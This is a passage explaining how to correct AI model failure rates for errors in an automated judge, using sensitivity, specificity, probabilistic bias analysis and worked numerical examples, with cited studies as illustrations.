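At a sensitivity of 0.80, increasing specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 nearly doubles the estimate, from 2.6% to 5.1%. A 20-point change in sensitivity has a smaller effect.

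The calculation can also start from a limit on the true failure rate and find the false positive rate needed to meet it. Suppose a company may release a model only if its true failure rate is below 4%. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80, an apparent rate of 5% meets this limit only if the judge's false positive rate is above about 1.9%. A reader can then consider whether a false positive rate that high is likely, without accepting the company's estimate.

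In probabilistic bias analysis, the analyst assigns each error rate a distribution, draws thousands of combinations and calculates a failure rate from each. Likely combinations therefore count for more than unlikely ones, whereas a table gives them the same prominence. Suppose the analyst considers every specificity between 0.97 and 0.99 equally likely, and every sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.90. The median estimate is then 3.8%, and 95% of the estimates fall between 2.6% and 5.3%. These figures leave out sampling error, which the analyst could include by also varying the apparent rate in each draw.

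Other distributions can reflect better information. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* fixed specificity at 1 on the grounds that false diagnoses of stress were unlikely. For sensitivity, it drew 20,000 values from a distribution that was flat between 0.80 and 0.90 and tapered off to limits of 0.75 and 0.95. An analyst with a small validation substudy can use a beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty in a proportion and narrows as the number of labels grows.

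Some draws may give impossible failure rates. If the analyst above allowed specificity to be as low as 0.94, a fifth of the draws would have a false positive rate above 5% and give a negative failure rate. The BrainScan study discarded impossible draws and reported the share it kept. Keeping only a small share suggests that the assumed ranges fit the data poorly.

The ranges are subjective, so an analyst could choose them to get a convenient answer. In this example, widening the range for specificity from 0.97–0.99 to 0.94–0.99 and discarding the impossible draws lowers the median estimate of the failure rate from 3.8% to 2.6%, with a 95% range of 0.1% to 5.2%. A company could therefore report a lower failure rate by assuming its judge has lower specificity.

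Publishing the uncorrected rate also involves an assumption, either that the judge is perfect or that its two kinds of error cancel exactly. Both are usually less plausible than a reasonable range. *Oral Health—Head and Neck Cancers*, which set its ranges from expert opinion and earlier validation studies, argues that such assumptions need to be reasonable but not perfect. Stating the ranges also lets critics substitute their own. This answers the objection only if the analyst publishes the reasons for each range, preferably before calculating the result. Even then, the 95% range follows from the analyst's assumptions and is not guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time.

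Correcting every group's failure rate with the same judge error rates can't change which group looks worse. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which measured how often models playing professionals disclosed that they were AI, used this kind of correction. It drew plausible pairs of error rates for its judge and applied each pair to every group. The ranking can change when the error rates differ between models. Suppose models A and B have apparent failure rates of 5% and 4%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.99 for B. The corrected failure rates are then 2.6% and 3.8%, so B is worse. The analyst should let the error rates differ between models unless there is evidence that they don't.

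Adding random errors to the labels has a similar limitation. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of how people and AI divide creative and practical decisions, simulated 300 datasets at each error rate, corrupting up to 30% of its judge's labels. It counts a finding as robust if it held in at least half of the datasets, and reports that all four of its main findings did. That threshold is lenient, and random errors don't show what would happen if the judge consistently favoured one side.

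Bias analysis also can't determine what counts as a failure. A range for specificity describes uncertainty about how often a judge departs from a definition of failure, so that definition has to be chosen first. If some clinicians consider a reply supportive and others think it encourages dependence, the analyst should run the calculation separately for each definition and report both results.
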